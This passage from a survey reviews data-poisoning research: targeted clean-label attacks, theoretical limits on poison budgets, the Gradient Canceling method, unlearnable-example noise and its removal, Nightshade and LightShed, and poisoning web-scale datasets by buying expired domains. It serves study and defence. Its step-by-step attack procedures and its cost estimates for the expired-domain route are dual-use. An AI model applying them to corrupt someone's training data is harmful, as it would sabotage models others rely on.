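The convex polytope attack had already used ResNet-18, so its figure in the fourth row is the original one. It did better with separate pre-training data. Every other attack did worse in every row, and feature collision almost stopped working against a modern network. Some of the poisons that the original papers called clean-label were visibly damaged, including an image of a cat that was unrecognisable.

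An attack on a physical object is also harder because two photos of the object are rarely identical. When Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the target image only by mirroring it, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%.

They also showed that a percentage is a poor way to state the budget. They kept 1% of the data poisoned while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Which attack ranks higher can therefore depend on the size of the dataset.

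One benchmark compares six attacks under the same conditions, limiting pixel changes to 8 levels and averaging results over 100 random targets. In its CIFAR-10 transfer test, the attacker controls 25 of 2,500 images. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time against a network the attacker knew, but only 8.5% against unknown networks. For the known network, the main results list success rates of 22% for feature collision and 33% for convex polytope, while the appendix lists 16% and 24%. None of the six attacks was both strong and reliable across settings.

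For networks trained from scratch with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on average, with 45% on the type of network it was crafted for and 8% on the least similar type. Geiping and colleagues report slightly higher figures on the same benchmark, and raised the average to 41% by crafting the poison against all three types of network together. The benchmark results therefore weaken the case for the older attacks much more than for gradient matching, whose poison an attacker can prepare for several possible victims.

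### Newer evidence

Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, along with four newer backdoors. On CIFAR-10, a defender who already had a few confirmed poisons could hold the three targeted attacks to a success rate of 5% or less. Without such examples, people are poor at spotting poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those that changed an image but kept its label.

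Success rates averaged over random targets can also mislead. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that they hide how much difficulty varies between targets. Shafahi and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their results for airplanes. An attacker who needs one specific photograph misclassified may have a much lower chance of success than the published rate, while one who can choose among many photographs may have a higher chance.

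An attacker who can change labels doesn't need these methods, and may not need to know much about the victim. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, the attacker knows which family of classifiers the victim uses, but not the loss function or the training procedure. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training labels, made a vehicle classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could have lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, but it is odd that accuracy didn't fall at all. Perhaps the clean model already misclassified many trucks in other ways, or small gains on other vehicles offset the loss.

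## How much poison does it take, and why are some learners harder to poison?

A successful attack shows that a given amount of poison can do a certain amount of damage. It doesn't show that less poison would be harmless, because someone may find a better attack. To determine whether smaller amounts are harmless, researchers have to prove limits that hold for every attack or for every learner.

### A limit on what a learner can guarantee

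Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, proved one of the oldest such limits. In their model, each training sample comes from the attacker with probability $\beta$ and is otherwise clean. A learner then can't guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if

$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an error rate, not a poison budget. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1% of the training set, which equals 10 poisons per 100 clean samples. In general, the guaranteed error rate can't be lower than the ratio of poisons to clean samples.

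The proof uses two situations that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose a mailbox receives four kinds of email. Adverts are always spam and personal letters are always legitimate. User A considers newsletters spam and invoices legitimate, while user B thinks the opposite. User A's spam is 90% adverts and 10% newsletters. The attacker supplies 9.1% of the spam samples, all of them invoices. A tenth of the remaining 90.9% are newsletters, so newsletters also make up 9.1%. For user B, whose spam is 10% invoices, the attacker supplies newsletters instead. Both users' spam samples are now 81.8% adverts, 9.1% newsletters and 9.1% invoices. The attacker does the same to the legitimate mail. More data won't help the filter distinguish the two users, so for at least one of them it will misclassify 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail.

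The filter could also flip a coin for each newsletter and invoice, which would get only 5% wrong for either user. Kearns and Li remark that their results also cover classifiers that flip coins, but this result doesn't. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes a learner that comes as close as desired to half the Kearns–Li error, which is the best any learner can do. Blanc also points out that the worst case depends on a single input that makes up a large share of the data. If no input is that common, a classifier that doesn't flip coins can do about as well as one that does.

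An attacker who replaces samples can do more harm than one who only adds them. If the attacker replaces 10% of the training set, the lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee is 20% if it makes no random choices and 15% if it does. This rate falls to 10% if the learner also has enough trustworthy unlabelled samples.

All these limits assume a deliberate attacker. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) states that if labels flip at random, many learning algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy with enough data, as long as the flip rate is below 50%. This helps explain why random label flips did so little damage in the earlier experiments.

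Kearns and Li also proved that if $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, a classifier that makes nearly as few mistakes as possible on a large enough poisoned training set has an error rate below $\varepsilon$. The limit on $\beta$ can't be much higher. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that flipping slightly more than $\varepsilon/2$ of the labels can push such a classifier's error rate up to $\varepsilon$. The attacker picks a region containing a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs and flips just over half of the labels there.

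Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes can take impractically long, so most learners minimise a smoother loss, such as the squared or hinge loss. One poisoned sample adds at most one to a count of mistakes, but it can add an enormous amount to these losses. A learner that minimises them can therefore do far worse than the best possible learner. With 3 poisons per 100 clean samples, the Kearns–Li limit is a 3% error rate, but a linear spam classifier described below reached about 35%.

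### Which models can poison produce?

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from a bad model with parameters $w$ and ask whether any poison could make the victim's training end there. Training can settle at $w$ only if the average gradient over all the data is zero. If $g_c(w)$ is the average gradient of the clean data, $g_p(w)$ that of the poison, and $r$ the number of poisons per clean sample, this means

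$$g_c(w) + r\, g_p(w) = 0$$

The model is "poisoning reachable" if some permitted poison satisfies this equation. With 3 poisons per 100 clean samples, the poison's average gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the clean data's and point the opposite way. Whether it can be that large depends on the loss.

Least-squares regression predicts a number $y$ as $w \cdot x$ and uses the loss $\frac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$, whose gradient is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. If the attacker sets $x = -g_c(w)$ and chooses $y$ so that $w \cdot x - y = 1/r$, the poison's gradient is $-g_c(w)/r$, which cancels the clean gradient exactly. This works for any model and any amount of poison. With one poison per thousand clean samples, the false $y$ must differ from the model's prediction by 1,000. Least squares therefore has the same weakness as the mean, unless the defender limits the values a sample can take.

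Logistic regression sorts samples into two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-t})$, where $t = y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive if the model classifies the sample correctly. The gradient is $-y\,x/(1+e^t)$, and its inner product with $w$ is

$$\langle w, g \rangle = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

For a model that gets most clean samples badly wrong, $t$ is mostly negative, so the clean data's average inner product is positive. The poison's must be negative to cancel it, which requires samples that the bad model classifies correctly. But the better a sample fits, the less it influences training. As $t$ grows, the denominator soon grows much faster than the numerator, and the expression never falls below about $-0.278$, which it reaches at $t \approx 1.28$. The poison can therefore cancel the clean gradient only if

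$$r \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{\langle w, g_c(w) \rangle}{0.278} \approx 3.6\, \langle w, g_c(w) \rangle$$

If the inner product is 0.05, $\tau$ is 0.18, so the attacker needs at least 18 poisons per 100 clean samples, or 15% of the whole set. With the usual 3%, the attacker can reach only models with an inner product below about 0.008. For two-class linear classifiers without limits on the features, Lu and colleagues prove that a budget above $\tau$ is also enough. In a test with two features, their attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only once the budget reached $\tau$.

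However, $\tau$ is the threshold for one particular model, and an attacker can choose among many that are equally bad. Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor leaves its predictions unchanged but can lower $\tau$. Suppose each sample has one feature, which is 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. A model with a weight of −0.01 gets every sample wrong, and the formula gives a $\tau$ of only 0.018, so fewer than 2 poisons per 100 clean samples would be enough. But their feature would have to be about 128 times as large as that of any clean sample. The attacker can't use such poisons if the features have limits, as pixel values do.

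For neural networks, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. The minimum also falls as the number of classes rises. With ten classes, the proven minimum is about a quarter of what the two-class formula gives, but Lu and colleagues found that the two-class figure predicted their results better.

### Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues built the Gradient Canceling attack on the reachability condition. The attacker

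1. picks a target model by directly changing the weights of a trained one, within a size limit, to make it inaccurate;
2. computes the average gradient of the clean data at that model;
3. takes a random selection of clean samples as the initial poison;
4. adjusts their features, but not their labels, to bring $g_c(w) + r\,g_p(w)$ as close to zero as possible.

Since the target model stays fixed, the attacker doesn't have to work out how the victim would retrain after each change. That was the hardest part of earlier attacks such as TGDA, and this attack did much more damage than they did. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points. "Clipped" means the poison stays within the range of the clean data. The last column gives the loss from overwriting the victim's weights with the target model's.

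| Victim | TGDA, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3%, clipped | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Weights overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 20.0 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.1 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 13.7 | not listed | 16.4 | 21.7 |

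Much of the extra damage came from pixel values that no clean image has. Even with clipping, Gradient Canceling did two to five times as much damage as TGDA. Earlier experiments on neural networks therefore found little damage partly because their attacks were weak.

The two-class formula gave thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 for these four targets, so reproducing them exactly would take roughly one to two and a half poisoned samples per clean sample. Yet 10% poison did between half and nine-tenths of the damage, because a model can be nearly as inaccurate as the target without matching it exactly. A high $\tau$ is therefore weak evidence that a learner is safe. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack assumes the attacker knows a lot, including the victim's architecture and clean training data.

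Reachability describes only where training can end, but the path it takes also matters. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports attacks with 1% contamination whose effects ranged from slower training to accuracy no better than random guessing. The poison slowed but couldn't stop training with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step size separately.

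### Why some datasets resist

The same learner can be fragile on one dataset and robust on another. Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data and no defences. On any one dataset, the attacks mostly did similar damage, but the damage varied enormously between datasets. These are the worst results for a linear SVM:

| Dataset | Error rate before | Increase in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
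|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult, census records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish, photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron, spam and legitimate email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives the increase for Dogfish as about 9 points, slightly more than the figure in its table. Results for logistic regression were similar. On two of the digit pairs, the increase was smaller than the poison rate. This is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, which applies to the least favourable data a learner could face.

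Suya and colleagues attribute the differences to three properties of the data, which they measure using the scores $w \cdot x$ the clean classifier gives samples. The separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes. The room is the distance between the highest and lowest scores a permitted poison could have. If the separation is large and the spread is small, few samples lie near the boundary, so moving it a little causes few mistakes. If the room is large, the attacker can place the poison where its loss, and hence its influence, is very large.

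A short argument shows how room limits the damage. The poisoned classifier minimises the total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so its total can't be higher than that of the clean classifier. With the hinge loss, the clean classifier loses at most $1 + R$ on any poison, where $R$ is the room. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed the average loss. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, this gives

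$$\text{error rate after poisoning} \;\le\; L_c + r\,(1 + R)$$

where $L_c$ is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data. If $L_c$ is 0.02 and $r$ is 0.03, a room of 2 limits the error rate to 11%. With a room of 20, the bound is 65%, which offers little reassurance.

The researchers worked out the best possible attack exactly for a simple case. The two classes follow bell curves along a single feature, and the classifier can choose only a boundary and which side is positive. The attacker puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the budget and the range are large enough, the classifier reverses which side it labels positive. For classes four standard deviations apart, this raises the error rate from 2.3% to 97.7%. With less poison or a narrower range, only the boundary moves. The further apart the classes are, the harder the reversal is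 to achieve and the more damage it does.

On the real datasets, the evidence is a correlation across a handful of cases. For Adult, the two ratios fit the increase in error only when calculated without the samples that the clean classifier already got wrong. Suya and colleagues also varied one factor at a time on MNIST, and vulnerability changed gradually with it, which suggests a causal link. On Enron, they filtered out extreme samples to reduce the room for poisoning points. This raised the ratio of separation to room from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still increased the error rate by 25.6 points, down from 31.9. The improvement was small, probably because the two classes overlapped as much as before.

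### The lethal dose for a single prediction

For targeted attacks, the measure is instead the number of poisoned samples needed to change one particular prediction. Let $n$ be the number of clean samples that even the best learner needs to classify the input correctly with some fixed high probability. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the training set has $N$ samples, even the best defence can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. At that level, about one sample in $n$ is poisoned, so a random batch just large enough to learn from contains one poisoned sample on average.

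With 50,000 training samples and an $n$ of 500, the dose would be on the order of 100 samples. Doubling the training set would double the dose, so the dose would remain the same share of the data. The rule leaves out a constant factor, so it describes how the dose grows but doesn't give an exact number. It also assumes that the attacker knows the clean distribution and can both insert and remove samples.

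Wang and colleagues prove this scaling for two simplified tasks. In the first, the input is one of $m$ equally likely items whose labels are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of $m$ samples before it is likely to have seen the target. A training set of $N$ samples contains about $N/m$ copies of the target, and an attacker who relabels all of them leaves no correct label for it in the data. In the second, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match $k$ groups with $k$ labels, so $n$ is on the order of $k$ and the dose is on the order of $N/k$.

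They also analyse $k$ bell-shaped classes, using a quantity $\Delta$ that shrinks as the target's distances to the two nearest class centres become more equal. They prove that a learner needs at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ samples, and that an attacker needs to poison at most a fraction of the training data on the order of $\Delta/k$. These results confirm the conjecture only if $k/\Delta$ samples are also enough to learn from, which may not be true when the classes are hard to tell apart.

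A biased coin shows how the conjecture can fail. Suppose an input has label 1 in 51% of cases and label 0 in the rest, and the learner must find the more common label. A majority vote over about 4,100 samples is right 90% of the time. For a training set of 410,000, the conjecture would put the dose on the order of 100 samples. But label 1 leads by about 8,200 samples, so the attacker would have to alter or insert thousands. The gap grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so the conjecture can't hold with one constant for all tasks. Suya and colleagues also consider the conjecture too pessimistic for attackers who only add samples, and they note that $n$ is usually unknown.

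The conjecture suggests that reducing the amount of data learners need would make them more robust. Wang and colleagues tested this with a defence that splits the training set into parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. With better data augmentation, the models reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 from half as much data, and the defence tolerated about twice as many poisoned samples. Smaller parts mean more voters, so this improvement follows from how the vote works. It doesn't test the conjecture itself, because it doesn't show that no other defence could do much better.

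### What later work has proved

Later proofs concern the error rate averaged over all possible targets. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the target and can replace a share $\beta$ of the training set. The learner doesn't know the target. If the learner's family of classifiers contains one that is always right, the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee is on the order of $d\beta$. Here $d$ is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers, $d$ is one more than the number of features.

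With 99 features and 0.01% of the data replaced, a targeted attacker can therefore force an error rate on the order of 1%, while an attacker who doesn't know the target can force at most about 0.02% on the best learner. To see why, suppose there are about $d$ rare inputs, each making up a share $2\beta$ of the data, and the label of one gives no information about the others. The attacker has enough poison to relabel half the copies of any one of these inputs, which leaves the learner guessing its label. An attacker who knows the target can do this whichever of the $d$ inputs it is. The result also agrees with the lethal dose rule, since a learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ clean samples to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

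Noisy labels make targeted poisoning more harmful. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. An attacker who knows that the next toss will be tails can relabel 100 tails as heads, which nearly always puts heads in the majority. A learner that predicts the majority would then be wrong almost every time instead of half the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner is vulnerable in this way on some task, where an attacker can make its error rate at least twice that of the best classifier in the family.

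*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomness limits the damage. The learner picks a classifier at random, and each classifier's probability falls exponentially with the number of mistakes it makes on the training data, so a few altered samples change the odds only slightly. The learner's error rate exceeds that of the best classifier by at most the order of $\sqrt{d\beta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee less. With $d = 1$ and 0.01% of the data replaced, the excess is on the order of 1%, compared with 0.01% when a perfect classifier exists. Another version in the paper gives the same guarantee even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance.

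Wang and colleagues expect handwritten 1s to be harder targets for poisoning than 6s, 8s or 9s, because models learn to recognise 1s from fewer examples. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* proposes two ways to estimate a target's difficulty without running an attack. One is the distance the model's parameters have to move before the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. The other is the threshold $\tau$ from Lu and colleagues, which gives the minimum amount of poison needed to produce the altered model.

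## What happens when an attacker can alter every training sample?

An attacker who can alter every training sample needs only tiny changes to make a neural network nearly useless on clean data. This attacker is often the data's owner, who wants to publish photographs without letting others train on them. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a social media company that alters its users' pictures before displaying them. The company keeps the originals, so it can still train on them.

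The pictures still have to look normal, so owners leave the labels alone and usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The result is clean-label poison. Because every sample is altered, the poison doesn't have to outweigh any clean data, as it would if the attacker could poison only 3% of the samples. Many papers on the subject call the owner the defender and use "attacker" for a trainer who finds a way to learn from the altered data.

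### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

A network stops learning from a sample once its loss on that sample is close to zero, because the gradient is then close to zero too. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, use this to protect images. They add noise $\delta_i$ to each image $x_i$ to make the training loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(w;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

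Here $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any colour value and $\epsilon$ is the limit on it. The owner

1. trains a network on the altered images for a few steps;
2. adjusts the noise on each image to lower that network's loss;
3. repeats both steps until the network makes almost no errors on the altered images.

Training in the first step has to be short, presumably because a well-trained network would fit the images without the noise.

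A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 altered in this way was 19.9% accurate on clean test images, down from 94.8%. Random guessing would give 10%. The noise also lowered the accuracy of three other types of network to between 19% and 29%. Using a single noise pattern for each class lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.4%.

The owner can also protect just one class. When Huang and colleagues added the same pattern to every picture of a bird and left the other classes unaltered, the trained network misclassified almost all clean pictures of birds, but its performance on the other classes hardly changed. In a test with photographs of 10,575 people, they altered only the photographs of 50 people. The trained network recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

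However, the same protection worked poorly against face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The network learned how to compare faces in general from the unaltered faces, and could then apply that skill to the protected people.

### Noise that points to the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues instead choose noise that maximises the loss. They train a network on clean data, keep its parameters fixed, and alter each image so that this network misclassifies it. Such images, called adversarial examples, were originally used to fool trained models. Training a ResNet-18 on them with their correct labels lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

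The noise works because it contains features of another class. Suppose the owner alters pictures of dogs until the fixed network classifies them as cats. A new network that trains on these pictures, still labelled "dog", learns to associate cat features with that label and classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found this pattern in their results. When they replaced the correct labels with the fixed network's wrong predictions, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. A trainer can't do this without the fixed network, which the owner keeps.

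On ImageNet, assigning each class a particular wrong class lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%, while noise that only maximised the loss lowered it to 36.6%.

Huang and colleagues had also tested loss-maximising noise and reported that it didn't stop a network from learning when each image had its own pattern. They adjusted the noise for 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for data augmentation, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

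### The shortcut explanation

Although the two methods have opposite objectives, both produce noise that acts as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels more easily than the image content does. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* by training linear classifiers on the noise alone, giving each pattern the label of its image. The classifiers fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the patterns from four attacks, but only 49.9% of the clean images. A network that relies on the shortcut does badly on clean images, which lack it.

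To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues made noise without using any images. They generated random points in a separate cluster for each class, turned each coordinate into an 8-by-8-pixel patch and scaled the result down until it was hard to see. Adding this noise to the training images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%. Generating it took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for loss-minimising noise. Without the patches, ordinary data augmentation made the noise ineffective.

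Linear separability is enough for the noise to work, but it isn't necessary. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterexample of autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule relates each pixel to its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of these patterns, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet the noise lowered a network's accuracy to 13.8%. A small convolutional network can separate the patterns, so the shortcut only has to be simple for the kind of network that trains on it.

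The same study found that networks trained on altered images can still learn something about the content. The researchers retrained only the last layer of such networks on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 70% with loss-maximising noise but only 40% with loss-minimising noise, compared with 36% for a network whose other layers had never been trained. Retraining the last layer isn't a good way to use 5,000 clean images, though, because Yu and colleagues reached 82.6% by training a whole network on that many clean images alone.

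### When only part of the data is altered

The damage largely disappears once the trainer has some clean data. Huang and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared training on everything with training on only the clean images:

| Share of images altered | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
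| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | none left |

When Yu and colleagues altered 90% of the images with the same kind of noise, accuracy was still 85.2%. An attacker who wants to ruin someone's model this way therefore needs control over practically all of the data.

An owner may be satisfied if the altered images are merely useless to the trainer. In the table, adding them always helped a little. With 80% altered, they raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while the unaltered originals would have raised it by 10.7. Across the four mixtures, the altered images gave roughly a quarter to a half of the gain the originals would have given. Loss-maximising noise sometimes worked better for the owner. When Fowl and colleagues altered half of ImageNet, including the altered half lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 61.2%.

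Newer noise may do more harm when altered data is mixed with clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) uses noise designed to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the data. Training on a clean half of the dataset gave 91.2% accuracy, and adding an altered half lowered this to 69.7%. A trainer who noticed the drop could leave out the altered half, which is what the owner wants.

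### Training through the noise

Adversarial training is the best-justified countermeasure. At each step, the trainer changes the current images, within a small limit, to maximise the network's loss, then trains on the result. This forces the network to learn features that small changes can't erase, instead of relying on faint noise.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explain why this works. If an original image $x$ differs from its altered version $x'$ by at most $\epsilon$, then $x$ is one of the images that the trainer's search around $x'$ covers, so

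$$\ell(w; x, y) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(w;\, x' + \delta,\, y)$$

The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises. If the trainer makes it small, the loss on the original image must be small too, even though the trainer never sees that image.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded with noise that minimises the loss of adversarial training itself. But by the inequality, if the noise makes that loss small for changes up to $\epsilon$, the loss on the originals is also small, so the noise can protect them only from a trainer who uses changes smaller than the noise. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested it against changes as large as the noise, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 87.1%.

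They also tried a much cheaper method, orthogonal projection. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the altered images, and its weights pick up the noise patterns. The trainer then removes the directions of those weights from every image. For CIFAR-10, this removes 10 of the 3,072 dimensions. The table shows the resulting accuracy on clean test images:

| Noise | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
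|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Loss-minimising, one pattern per image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Loss-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Loss-maximising | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Synthetic, linearly separable | 25.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |

Adversarial training worked against all of these, but it lowered accuracy on clean data by about seven points. It failed against an attack that changes a single pixel by an unlimited amount, as one would expect from the inequality, but projection restored accuracy in that case to 87.9%. Adversarial training is also slow, and it can reduce accuracy far more on large datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 47.9% when it was adversarially trained on clean data.

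### Compressing the noise away

Ordinary image processing can be just as effective. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested greyscale conversion and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, against 12 kinds of noise and restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to an average of 81.7%. Greyscale conversion alone raised accuracy under loss-minimising noise from 21.1% to 93.0%, almost as high as with clean training data.

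Some owners have responded by accounting for compression when they search for noise. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), this lowered a trainer's accuracy after JPEG compression from 63% to 39%, which is still well above guessing. For trainers, *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes a neural network that learns to compress images, which removed more of the noise than JPEG did at a similar image quality.

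### Models that already know what a cat looks like

Most of these experiments start from random weights, but many developers start from a pretrained network. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that such networks learn a good deal from supposedly unlearnable images. Their method, BAIT, is meant to prevent this. It takes an image from one class, adds the noise pattern of another, and adjusts the pattern until a pretrained network gives the image the second class's label. The noise therefore has to override content that the network already recognises.

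The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy after training on altered CIFAR-10 images. The last column adds JPEG compression at quality 10, a very low setting, to the pretrained case:

| Noise | Random initial weights | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained, heavy JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not listed | 84.1% | 74.0% |
| Loss-minimising | 16.4% | 61.8% | 74.5% |
| Robust loss-minimising | 15.2% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
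| Synthetic, linearly separable | 13.5% | 54.2% | 71.0% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% | 68.1% |

BAIT held up well against milder compression, keeping accuracy at 27.5% even at quality 20. At quality 10, accuracy was 68.1%, only about six points below the result for clean images with the same compression. Li and colleagues discount this result because the compressed images look badly damaged, but a trainer cares about test accuracy, not how the training images look. BAIT's noise also stays within the usual limit of 8 levels, so the inequality behind adversarial training applies to it.

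BAIT still worked when the victim's network had been pretrained on a different dataset from the one used to craft the noise, at least when the victim retrained every layer. A trainer who freezes the early layers may be harder to stop, since *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that frozen layers greatly weaken the protection. Noise crafted with the victim's exact pretrained weights restored some of it, but an owner who publishes a photograph cannot know which weights a stranger will use, and with other weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more.

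### Nightshade and the single concept

A method that must alter nearly all of a scraped dataset is of little use to an artist whose pictures make up a tiny part of it. *Nightshade* (2023) instead describes a targeted attack on text-to-image generators, which learn from captioned pictures. The attack corrupts what a generator draws for a chosen concept.

Suppose the concept is "dog". The artist publishes a correctly captioned picture of a dog that the tool has altered to resemble a cat in the generator's internal representation. *GLEAN* (2024) describes this mismatch between what people see in the image and how the model represents it. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures may draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The poison competes mainly with clean pictures of dogs, which probably explains why few samples are enough. The method resembles a feature collision, but affects every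 request for the concept instead of one chosen image.

Nightshade's designers hope it will encourage developers to license their training data. Like protest campaigns that feed bad data to web crawlers, it is meant to make unauthorised scraping more costly. This works only if developers can't easily find and repair the poisoned pictures.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer can detect and remove the noise Nightshade adds to pictures. Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures, which gives a developer plenty of examples of its noise to learn from. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. It then estimates the noise and subtracts it from the picture. It also worked on Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style from a model. Detection alone might suit an artist, since a developer who discards the pictures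 no longer trains on them, but removing the noise defeats the protection by making the pictures usable again.

Artists could switch to a new tool that LightShed hasn't been trained on, but they can't update pictures that someone has already downloaded. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that published data has to withstand future methods as well as current ones. Some newer removal methods don't need examples of the noise. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) removed protective noise using general-purpose image generators and a simple text prompt. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, this worked better than existing specialised attacks and left the pictures useful to the attacker.

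## How can an outsider get altered data into a training set?

The spam attackers of 2008 only had to send email, because the filter trained on whatever arrived. Most researchers since then have assumed that the attacker's samples are already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two practical ways for an outsider to put samples into large collections of web data.

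### Buying the domains behind old links

Some image collections are too large, or legally too risky, to publish as files, so the publisher releases a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images from the original sites. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, works this way. The images at those addresses can change after the list is published. If a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer downloads something other than what the publisher saw.

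In 2022, 0.71% of the images listed in LAION-400M were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the listed images, about 40,000, for $60 a year. Older lists have more dead links, but new lists have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total, because domains had expired during the nearly a year it took to compile the list.

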